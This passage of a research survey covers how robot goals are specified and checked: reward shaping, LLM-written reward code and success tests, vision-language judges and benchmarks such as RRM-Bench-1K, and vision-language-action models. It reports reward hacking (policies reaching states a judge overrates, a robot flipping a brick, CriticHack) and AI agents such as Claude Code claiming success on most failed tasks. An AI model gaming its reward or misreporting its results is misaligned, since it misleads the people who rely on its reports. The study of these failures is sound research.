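There is a known protection. Let Φ(s) be a measure of progress in state s, such as closeness. In place of paying for closeness itself, the function pays for the change in it:

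F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, standing still earns nothing, and the payments over the whole approach add up to the plate's total gain in closeness. Shaping of this form never changes which policy is best. Wang and colleagues did not require their models to use it, and the rewards that the models wrote carry no such guarantee.

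### Agents that also choose their goals

So far a person has supplied the request. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an agent named LMA3 that starts without any goals. It acts in a simulated kitchen that consists entirely of text, and ChatGPT plays three roles:

- As relabeller, it reads the record of what the agent did and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was aiming for them.
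- As goal generator, it proposes a harder goal and breaks it into two to four subgoals that the agent has already mastered.
- As reward function, it reads the record and judges whether the agent achieved each goal.

Colas and colleagues use the term "reward function" for the last role, but no code is involved, only a prompt and an answer.

Over 10,000 attempts, the agent collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, including "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". Colas and colleagues had separately written 69 goals that people might care about, such as slicing a potato, and never showed them to the agent. By the end, the agent had stored action sequences that achieved 98% of these goals. Replaying a stored sequence always worked because the kitchen was identical at the start of every attempt, but the agent could not have used the sequences in a different kitchen.

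ChatGPT's judgements matched human labels for 91% of successes and 91% of failures. A false success does lasting damage because the agent stores the sequence as a way to reach the goal and may build larger goals on top of it. The judging was also slow, and each run of 10,000 attempts cost about $240 in calls to the model. A program, once written, can check millions of attempts for almost nothing. But it's hard to imagine a short program that tests for a goal like "waste food".

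An agent that invents goals this freely needs a way to choose among them. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, favours goals on which the agent's success rate is changing and uses a language model to pick out the ones that people would find interesting. Without the second filter, an agent can spend its time on endless learnable but trivial variations. MAGELLAN, by Loris Gaven and colleagues (2025), trains the agent to predict its own progress and extends these predictions to goals with related meanings, so the agent can estimate which goals are worth practising without trying each one.

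Both filters assume the goal test is correct. If the test for "tidy the kitchen" passes whenever the knife is in a drawer, the agent's success rate will rise, and the goal will look like a good one to practise.

People also invent goals for themselves, and Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, argue that programs are a good model of these goals. They asked people to make up single-player games in a simulated environment and translated each game into a program that reads a record of play and returns a score. For example, a game might give one point for each ball in a bin, but only if the player threw it from behind a line. Each program has separate parts for the objects, the order of events and the scoring, and Davidson and colleagues used a computer to recombine such parts into new games that resemble human ones.

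*SEES* (2026) applies these ideas to a simulated household robot. It splits long tasks into short ones, finds the short task that most often causes failure, and has GPT-5.6-Sol write a true-or-false success test for it in Python, so a person doesn't have to. The robot then practises that task from situations it has already met. After three rounds, success on long tasks the robot had never practised rose slightly, from 3.5% to 6.1% for one robot model and from 6.0% to 7.1% for another.

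### How often the code misses the description

Many checks on generated reward code show only that it runs. The unit tests in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) check that a function executes and that its output has the right shape and type. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) reports that almost 90% of 600 generated functions ran, and almost all of them did when the model analysed the simulator's code first. The function that leaves a robot holding a plate beside the rack would pass these checks. *RoboPlayground* (2026) separately records whether the code for a task compiles, whether the simulation runs for ten steps without crashing, and whether people shown pictures of the scene judge that it matches the description.

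*SEES* measures generated success tests most directly. It had GPT-5.6-Sol write tests for 18 short kitchen tasks and compared them with the official tests of the benchmark, RoboCasa365, on 900 attempts by the same robot policy. The generated and official tests agreed on 95.9% of attempts, but this average hides how unevenly the disagreements were spread. The tests agreed every time on 13 tasks, so all of the roughly 37 disagreements fell within the other five, where they make up about 15% of attempts.

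The official tests also contain errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the hand-written tests of three robot benchmarks and found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. RoboCasa365 had 18 of the defects, and 17 of those let unfinished work pass. One of its tests counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as being inside the cup. So a generated test isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the official one, or right when it agrees. Repairing the official tests changed up to 6.1% of a policy's results on RoboCasa365, about as large as the disagreement that *SEES* measured.

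Song and colleagues' method depends on the goal test being code. A language model describes what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts. It then builds a scene in the simulator where the two should give different results, and runs the original test on it. A second model, which has not seen the code, looks at pictures of the scene and decides whether the robot did the task. In one scene, the test was supposed to check that a mouse was on a stand, but it passed while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm up in the air. The code checked whether the gripper had received the command to open, and the fingers hadn't moved yet. The variable gripper_holds_plate in the dishwasher example could fail in the same way. Two people checked and confirmed all 61 defects. The same kind of audit should work on code written by a language model, and it shows which line to repair for each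 defect it finds.

Shaping is harder to get right than a true-or-false test. When a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the shaping function from a basic prompt, Wang and colleagues' agents reached 58.3% success on DoorKey-8×8. Nearly all the variation came from which function the model wrote, and repeated training on the same function gave almost the same result each time. The functions gave too much reward for small steps, and they often contained errors about the simulator, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. In LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, generated rewards lowered success to 38.2%, from 64.4% without shaping.

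Wang and colleagues then gave three models full documentation and a list of common mistakes. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded with each model's first function and with the version it revised using training results.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8: first | DoorKey-8×8: revised | KeyCorridor: first | KeyCorridor: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
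| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The documentation eliminated the detectable misunderstandings of the simulator. Stronger models did better at the first attempt, though not always. Revision raised the success rate in five of the six cases and lowered it in the other, but each rate comes from ten training runs, and none of the six differences is statistically reliable.

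A much worse figure comes from software engineering, where a goal test is a set of checks that a program must pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra checks to close loopholes in existing ones. Of the 105 new checks that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the known correct solution. One had a wrong file path, and another required the opposite of what the documentation described. The sample covers only a handful of tasks, all chosen because their tests had seemed faulty, so the rate can't be applied to kitchen tasks. The researchers caught these errors by running each check against a correct solution, but there usually isn't one for a new household request.

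### Reading the state of a real room

The usual objection to writing goals as code is that a real kitchen doesn't supply variables such as state.plate. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their reward code "does not need to handle perception".

This matters less for training, because the reward function is needed only while the policy learns, and that can happen in simulation. Xie and colleagues trained a policy this way and then ran it on a real robot arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. The policy still needed the cubes' positions, which the researchers estimated with image-segmentation software and a depth camera. Yu and colleagues' controller uses the reward while the robot moves, so it depends on such estimates throughout. Their real robot found objects with an image detector, fitted a box around each one, and located the table from a printed marker. Both demonstrations involved a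 few solid objects on a table.

A robot in a home also has to determine when it has finished a task, and it can't use a simulator to check. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, on robot tasks. Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failures, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The researchers then wrote checks for grasping and placing that used only camera measurements and the robot's sensors. The checks were right on 88.6% of 149 human-labelled cases. They were more accurate on grasps (97.3%), where the robot's fingers provide evidence, than on placements (80.0%), where the object has left the hand.

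In one comparison, an agent that was told when an action had failed still claimed success in 81.2% of its failed attempts, compared with 87.5% without that feedback. A task can fail even when every grasp and placement succeeds, so checks on single actions cannot replace a test of the whole goal.

*SEES* uses a small trained network, rather than its practice tests, which read the simulator's state, to decide when the robot should move on to the next step of a long task. The network reads the robot policy's internal signals, and it wrongly reported success in 3.3% of the cases where the step was unfinished. But training it required recordings with the moment of completion marked, which a newly worded goal doesn't come with.

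Better position estimates will improve the score on placements, but a program that tests whether plates are clean also needs a sensor, or a model that interprets camera images, to provide a value for cleanliness.

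## Letting a vision-language model judge whether the goal is met

If a model can tell from a camera image whether a plate is clean, it may also be able to tell whether the whole goal has been met, without a program around it. In this approach, the goal stays a sentence, and a vision-language model (VLM) judges from images or video whether, or how far, the agent has achieved it.

The strongest argument for using a vision-language model as the judge is that one model can serve every task. A program tests for a single goal, so the work of writing and checking programs grows with each task a robot takes on. With a model as judge, only the sentence describing the goal changes, and nobody has to foresee which predicates a request will need. The model also works from camera images, so it doesn't need a simulator's variables or estimates of where everything in the room is.

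Some goals are also easier to recognise than to define. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth. A program would have to track many points on the cloth, and the points that matter change from one fold to the next, but a photograph is enough to show whether the cloth is folded. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models are better at judging whether a goal is met, so the goal tests should improve as the models do, without anyone rewriting the goals.

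### Similarity between an image and a sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues built their judge from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn text and images into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. CLIP's training on captioned images gives an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. If g is the vector for the goal sentence and s the vector for the current image, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

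R(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖).

The reward is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

They used this reward to train a simulated humanoid, with goals as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of eight poses with 100% success: kneeling, the splits, the lotus position, raised arms and standing up. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers rated the videos, counting a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Apart from standing up, the robot learned these poses only with the largest public version of CLIP.

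Much of an image has nothing to do with the goal, such as the colour of the floor, but all of it affects s. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", that describes the scene without the goal. Let L be the line through the baseline and goal vectors, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s. When α is 1, the only thing that counts is how far the image lies along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot". When α is 0, the formula reduces to the cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(g · s) for vectors of length 1. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

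How well the judge worked also depended on how realistic the images were. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, the agent learned nothing useful from the standard line drawing. It reached 100% success once the hill and the car had realistic textures.

A similarity score has no natural cut-off. It may be higher for a kneeling robot than for a standing one, but no particular value means the robot is kneeling. Clean and dirty plates in a rack also look alike, so their scores may be hard to tell apart.

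### Comparing two states

Wang, Sun and colleagues found that CLIP scores were noisy, and so were the scores that a more capable VLM gave when they asked it to rate an image from 0 to 1. They therefore asked the VLM which of two images was closer to the goal. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the system stores the camera images.
2. The system draws pairs of images at random. For each pair, the VLM describes how well each image meets the goal, and then answers "first", "second" or "no difference". The system discards the pairs with no difference.
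3. A separate reward network learns to give the preferred image in each pair a higher reward.
4. The system recomputes the rewards for everything the robot has done so far, and the policy trains on them.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the rewards r₀ and r₁ of two images into the probability that image 1 is the better one:

P(1 beats 0) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)).

The loss is −ln of the probability that the network gave to the VLM's choice. Suppose the network gives a half-folded cloth a reward of 1 and a folded one a reward of 2. It then gives a probability of 0.73 that the VLM will choose the folded cloth. The loss is 0.31 if the VLM chooses the folded cloth and 1.31 if it chooses the half-folded one.

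On seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding cloth and straightening a rope, this method trained better policies than CLIP similarity or direct scores did. But adding 10 to both rewards leaves P unchanged, so the comparisons show only which state is better, not whether either meets the goal. A robot can use the reward to get closer to a folded cloth, but it needs another test to decide when to stop.

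### Grading a finished attempt

A judge that grades a whole attempt can supply that test. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to watch a video of an attempt and grade its final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means every requirement is met. They chose grades after an experiment in simulation. Policies learned nearly as well from a judge that estimated progress as from the simulator's true reward, but clearly worse from a judge that answered only yes or no.

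Such a judge has to learn what failure looks like, but collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot.
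- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot never finishes.

A VLM then checked each example against the grading rules and rejected the doubtful ones. Combining the rest with real attempts from RoboArena, a project where people grade robots on a wide range of tasks, produced 45,072 training examples. People checked all 2,831 test examples.

The larger of the two resulting judges was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.691 for the best general model tested, GPT-5 mini (2025). Removing the constructed failures from the smaller judge's training raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena part of the test, however, where the failures are real, the error hardly changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that the constructed failures help a judge generalise to other robots and scenes. But the rest of the test contains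 failures made by the same two methods as those in training, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise those methods.

Better evidence comes from training real robots. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, before training and after training with three reward sources.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
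| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

### Scoring progress over time

A grade at the end of an attempt doesn't show the robot which movements helped, so other judges score every moment. *TOPReward* (2026) does this without training. It gives a VLM longer and longer stretches of the video, prompts it each time to judge whether the robot has completed the instruction, and computes the score from the probability of the answer "True". The score tends to rise during a successful demonstration.

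A model can also learn to estimate progress. The usual label for frame t of a demonstration with T frames is t/T, so the halfway frame counts as 50% done. A failed attempt has no such label, because its progress may rise, stall and fall. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, get around this by adding comparisons. Nobody needs to know how far a failed attempt got in order to say that a successful one was better. Their model, Robometer, minimises the sum of three losses:

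L = L(progress) + L(preference) + L(success).

The progress loss uses the t/T labels, the preference loss asks which of two videos better fulfils the instruction, and the success loss asks at each frame whether the robot has finished. The pairs of videos for the preference loss come from three sources:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same task;
- attempts at two different tasks, where the one that doesn't match the instruction must lose and gets zero progress throughout;
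- a demonstration and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

All videos in a comparison have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

The next table shows what each addition contributed on 976 videos from scenes not in the training data. Value-order correlation measures how steadily the score rises with time in successful videos. Kendall's τ measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

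| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking of attempts improved greatly, but the correlation with time barely changed. A judge can therefore produce convincing progress curves for successful attempts and still be poor at recognising failures.

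Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained a real robot to put a bowl on a table. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the judge, and to 55% with the smaller version of RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success, and the training reinforced the mistake.

### How high to set the threshold for "yes"

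A judge that gives a probability still needs a threshold above which its answer counts as a yes. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot's policy partly on attempts that a video model generated by predicting what the cameras would show. A small VLM, fine-tuned on real attempts, judged which of the generated ones succeeded, and the policy then learned from those. When asked for a plain yes or no, the VLM judged too many attempts successful, so an attempt was accepted only if the VLM gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8.

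They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that people had labelled, 22 of them successes:

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

Precision rose from 15/23 (65%) to 10/12 (83%), while recall fell from 15/22 (68%) to 10/22 (45%). Precision mattered more to Guo and colleagues because they could generate 500 imagined attempts for each task. They could do without half of the successes, but every accepted failure would teach the robot something wrong. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% when it learned only from real successes. A robot that used the same threshold to decide when to stop would often keep working after it had finished the task.

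A threshold chosen in one setting may not suit another. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge that compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". On new recordings of a robot from the training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. On robots and laboratories outside the robot training data, it was 78.2%, no better than the 79.4% the same model scored before that training. The typical gap between the judge's stated probability and the actual success rate was also larger there, at 0.15 compared with 0.03 for the familiar robot.

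Some videos don't show whether the goal was met. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure.

### Five questions a judge can answer

Researchers use the word "reward" for similarities, preferences, grades, progress scores and probabilities. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them into five families by the question each method's direct output answers.

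| Family | Question | Number of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | RoboReward's grade |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | 29 | CLIP similarity, the *TOPReward* score |
| Relative | Which is better? | 23 | the reward network in *RL-VLM-F* |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | 26 | RynnValue's estimate of the seconds left |
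| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | 24 | Robometer's progress, success and preference scores |

How a model's estimate should change after an event depends on what the model was asked to estimate. If a robot drops a cup that it can easily pick up again, estimated progress should fall at once and the estimated number of seconds left should rise, but the estimated chance of eventual success may hardly change. All three could be expressed as a number between 0 and 1, but anyone who used one in place of another would misread it.

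### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang, Lin and colleagues also tested how reliable such judges are. In an ordinary successful video, the task advances as time passes and the robot moves, so a judge can score well just by tracking elapsed time or motion. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of real robots running trained policies on 52 tasks, so the failures are real. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes progress. Annotators also marked whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task.

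Four sets of videos, which the researchers call contrast suites, separate success from the things that usually accompany it:

| Suite | Example | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot presses a switch, but the switch doesn't flip | Score it below an attempt that has the effect |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot grasps and releases an object properly, but in the wrong place | Score it below an attempt that follows the instruction |
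| Success later undone | The robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Decisive view missing | The wrist camera doesn't show where the object ended up | Decline to answer, or become less certain |

The wrong-object suite also includes attempts that skip an item or do things in the wrong order.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 models and methods designed for robots, seven general VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

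In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time. TOPReward did so 38% of the time, below the 44% expected from a random choice. Of 34 failed attempts from the suites on missing effects and broken instructions, TOPReward gave 56% a score typical of complete success, compared with 9% for Robometer, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3% for Flora-Rewarder, a large model trained to grade robots.

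The researchers also compared the reference score from one second to the next. It changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of these changes were falls. A judge that always answered "rising" would be right 90% of the time, so the F1 score on the falls is more informative than accuracy. The table shows this score alongside a filtering test, which measures how many of the attempts in a judge's top tenth were fully complete.

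| Judge | Complete attempts in its top tenth | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 93% | 0.072 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 0.366 |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 47% | – |

The 0.366 is the best result of all 27. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved it by scoring every frame of a video at once. It detected 24% of the falls, and 74% of the falls it reported were real. When it was given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. RoboReward's five grades were too coarse to register most changes. Many of the other specialised judges reported falls that hadn't happened, and the median one did so at a quarter of the moments when the task was advancing.

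These results also undermine value-order correlation, the measure that barely changed in Robometer's tests. It shows whether a score rises with time, so a control that ignored the video and reported the elapsed time got a perfect 1.000. RoboReward scored 0.807 and had the lowest F1 on falls among the specialised judges.

When the robot put an object down in the wrong place, the general VLMs were hardly more likely to report a loss of progress than at any other moment. They were far more likely to report one when the robot dropped an object. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge compares the destination with the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback. The specialised judges did somewhat better on wrong placements, but none caught more than half of them. There were only 54 wrong placements, so the ranking of individual judges on them is uncertain.

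Another way to test whether a judge uses the instruction is to shorten it. The researchers took moments when the robot had finished one part of a task but not the whole, and had each judge score them under both the full instruction and an instruction for that part alone. The general VLMs, scoring whole videos, correctly gave a higher score under the shorter instruction in 68% to 90% of cases. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialised judge, did so in only 29% to 38%, which suggests that they made little use of the instruction.

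Judges responded better when the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, but VLAC-Cut, the specialised judge with the best F1 on falls from a single camera (0.272), detected 15%. This evidence is limited because all 66 losses come from seven attempts. In one attempt, the robot knocked over the shelf it had been filling with books. The researchers plotted nine judges' scores for this attempt. Five fell to nearly zero, two ended higher than before, and Flora-Rewarder's stayed near 0.5.

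**Missing views.** Hiding the decisive evidence lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 judges in this test. The benchmark also includes 22 videos from cameras that don't show the task. When comparing neighbouring frames from these videos, six of the seven general VLMs still reported progress at 55% to 99% of the moments when the task state changed out of view.

None of the 27 could report that the evidence was insufficient. For the general VLMs, this was partly because the researchers' instructions required them to answer "better" or "worse", or to give a number for every frame. A user could allow the answer "can't tell", like the "unknown" result in *Physical AI*, but nobody has yet measured how reliably these models would use it.

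Limited camera views also cause some of the other errors. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score on falls rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with all three.

### Choosing attempts and guiding steps

Defenders of these judges can reply that many uses don't require a judge to detect every fall. To pick the best of several finished attempts, or to choose examples for training, a judge only has to rank them correctly. If it gives 0.9 to a complete attempt and 0.6 to one that failed near the start, the second score is far too high, but the choice is still correct. RoboReward, for example, filters attempts almost perfectly even though it misses nearly all falls.

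Using a judge to guide every step is harder than using it to check the final result. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a judge, the more accurate the judge needs to be, because the policy will learn to reach situations that the judge overrates. For example, a robot rewarded for appearing to wipe with a cloth may never remove the stain. A judge that monitors a robot at work also has to detect a falling plate as it falls, because a correct verdict at the end comes too late to save it.

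The shaping formula rewards only changes in progress, which gives some protection against the judge's mistakes. When later rewards count in full, a temporary mistake in the middle of an attempt cancels out, and the total reward depends on the final score, which the best judges give fairly accurately. A mistake that lasts until the end does affect the total, as happened with the judges that still gave credit after the shelf fell.

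Robometer's results show that an imperfect judge can guide training successfully. It caught only about a quarter of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K, yet training with it raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of practice. Longer training gives the policy more time to learn behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a fixed judge increased both successes and wrong-object failures. A judge's verdict may also depend on the instruction's wording, which a separate benchmark, RoboRMBench, tests with paraphrases. Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend trying a judge first on choosing between attempts and rejecting known failures, then on small, controlled changes to a policy, and only after that as the reward for full training.

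## Leaving the goal in words and letting the agent act on them

A model that judges success from video still needs a separate system to choose the robot's movements. Two groups of researchers would give that system the goal as a sentence, without first translating it into a condition or a program. Roboticists who build vision-language-action models (VLAs) argue that one network can learn what instructions require if it trains on images, words and movements together. Some AI safety writers argue that an agent is safer when its goal is a sentence people can read than when it comes from training on reward. Both groups rely on the model having learned what the words mean before it receives the goal.

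### From an instruction to movements

The roboticists' main argument is that nobody can record a robot handling every object in every kitchen, but the web has pictures and descriptions of most of them. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model trained on this material. It then trains on robot recordings, each of which pairs an instruction with camera images and the movements that carried it out. If this works, the robot can pick up a kind of object that appears only in the web data.

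Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence built to tidy homes it had never seen. It carries out an instruction such as "put away the dishes" in a repeating cycle:

1. The system turns the instruction, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints into tokens and feeds them to a single network.
2. The network writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
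3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, uses the images, the joint positions and the subtask to produce a short sequence of movements for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, which change 50 times a second. No other program plans a path or checks for collisions.
5. The robot takes new images and continues. It updates the subtask less often than the movements.

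Let o stand for what the robot observes, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ′ for the subtask and a for the movements. The model splits the probability of a subtask and a set of movements into two factors:

p(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = p(ℓ′ | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, ℓ′).

The last factor does not include the instruction ℓ, so the user's words affect the movements only through the subtask. If the network outputs "pick up the plate" nine times out of ten and "pick up the book" the other time, the robot will reach for the book one time in ten, however accurate the action expert is.

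The action expert produces movements by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random numbers into a useful output. In training, the system mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all movement). The network learns to predict the difference ω − a. When the robot is working, the system starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten steps. If the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right movement is 0.8, the difference is −1.2, so with perfect predictions each step adds 0.12 and the tenth reaches 0.8. The words influence the arm through these predictions, which the network makes from the images and the subtask.

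This cycle has no separate test of whether the goal has been reached. The network learned to imitate demonstrations, and people scored its work against a checklist, giving about 50% for putting half the dishes in the sink.

π0.5 provides some good evidence for the roboticists' argument. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase showed mobile robots doing household tasks, yet it could put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket in three real homes that were new to it. When Black and colleagues left out the web data, performance on whole household tasks hardly changed, but the robot became significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. That is the result one would expect if the meanings of words carry over from the web to the robot.

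The full model, which wrote each subtask in words before acting, did best, and even beat a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best version also trained on subtasks but went straight from the instruction to movements when it ran, so most of the benefit came from having subtasks in the training data rather than from writing them out at run time. The full model still made mistakes in choosing subtasks, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

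### A second model that gives the commands

π0.5 handles fairly simple requests. "Clean up only the trash, but not dishes" is harder, because the robot has to leave out part of what it usually does. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, put a separate VLM above π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The upper model reads the request, looks at the camera images and issues a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It issues a new one every second, or immediately if the user speaks. When someone says "that's not trash", it can see which object they mean and have the robot put the bowl back.

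Robot recordings don't come with requests like these, so Shi and colleagues generated them. They cut recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then showed a large VLM the images and the label, and asked what a user might have said to prompt that action. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" They used these pairs to train the upper model to turn requests into commands.

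Shi and colleagues compared Hi Robot with alternatives on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, running each method 20 times per task. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot scored over 40% higher on average than the same robot taking commands from GPT-4o, which sometimes called every object a plate or a spoon and once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer general model might do much better.

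On its own, π0 often cleared the whole table when someone had asked for only the yellowish things, even after training on the same made-up requests. Images of a messy table resembled its training data, so it did what it usually did instead of following the request. When a human expert gave the commands, however, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly. Its main weakness was working out what to do, and separating that job from controlling the movements gave the request more influence over the robot's behaviour.

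Physical Intelligence has since added inputs that help specify how the robot should do a task, while the task itself is still given in words. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe. Their model can therefore also receive images of what the cameras should show when the next step is complete, which an image generator produces from the current view and the subtask. The prompt can also include a target speed and a quality score from 1 to 5. During training, these labels let the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because it learns which movements go with a score of 5.

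### What LIBERO measures

Many VLA papers report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, created it to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can reuse what it knows and avoid forgetting it. They provided 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Researchers most often use four suites of ten:

| Suite | What the tasks share | What differs |
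|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate | Which of two identical bowls to use, given by its location |
| Object | Pick up an object and place it | The object |
| Goal | The same objects in the same layout | What the robot has to do with them |
| Long | Several steps in a row | Objects, layout and goal |

Each task has a PDDL goal, such as In(A, B), and the simulation ends when every predicate is true. So even when the goal stays in words, a logical condition determines whether the robot succeeded.

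A robot can score well without understanding the sentence it is given. In Liu and colleagues' original LIBERO experiments, policies that received a full description of the task did no better than policies that received only its ID. With so few tasks, a policy can treat the sentence as a label for the set of demonstrations to copy. Those policies were much simpler than today's VLAs, but the benchmark still allows the same shortcut. *AxisGuide* (2026) shows that the demonstrations for each Spatial task place the bowl in roughly the same region, so it introduces a modified version that moves the bowl elsewhere. The Goal suite is the hardest to pass while ignoring the words, because the scene looks the same in every task. Even there, a robot only needs to tell ten familiar sentences apart, and it may still fail when someone rephrases one.

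### The case for a goal people can read

The safety argument concerns language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to decide what to do. In the design described by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, text files hold the agent's goals, beliefs, observations and plans. The program passes the relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan that determines what the agent does next. In one simulated town, a character named Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

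They argue that this design avoids two well-known problems with training an agent on reward. The first is that designers often reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can instead receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a language model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

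The other problem can arise even when the reward is right. An agent trained to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys when they were plentiful, because keys had always led to reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that keys are only for opening chests, and to take no more than it needs.

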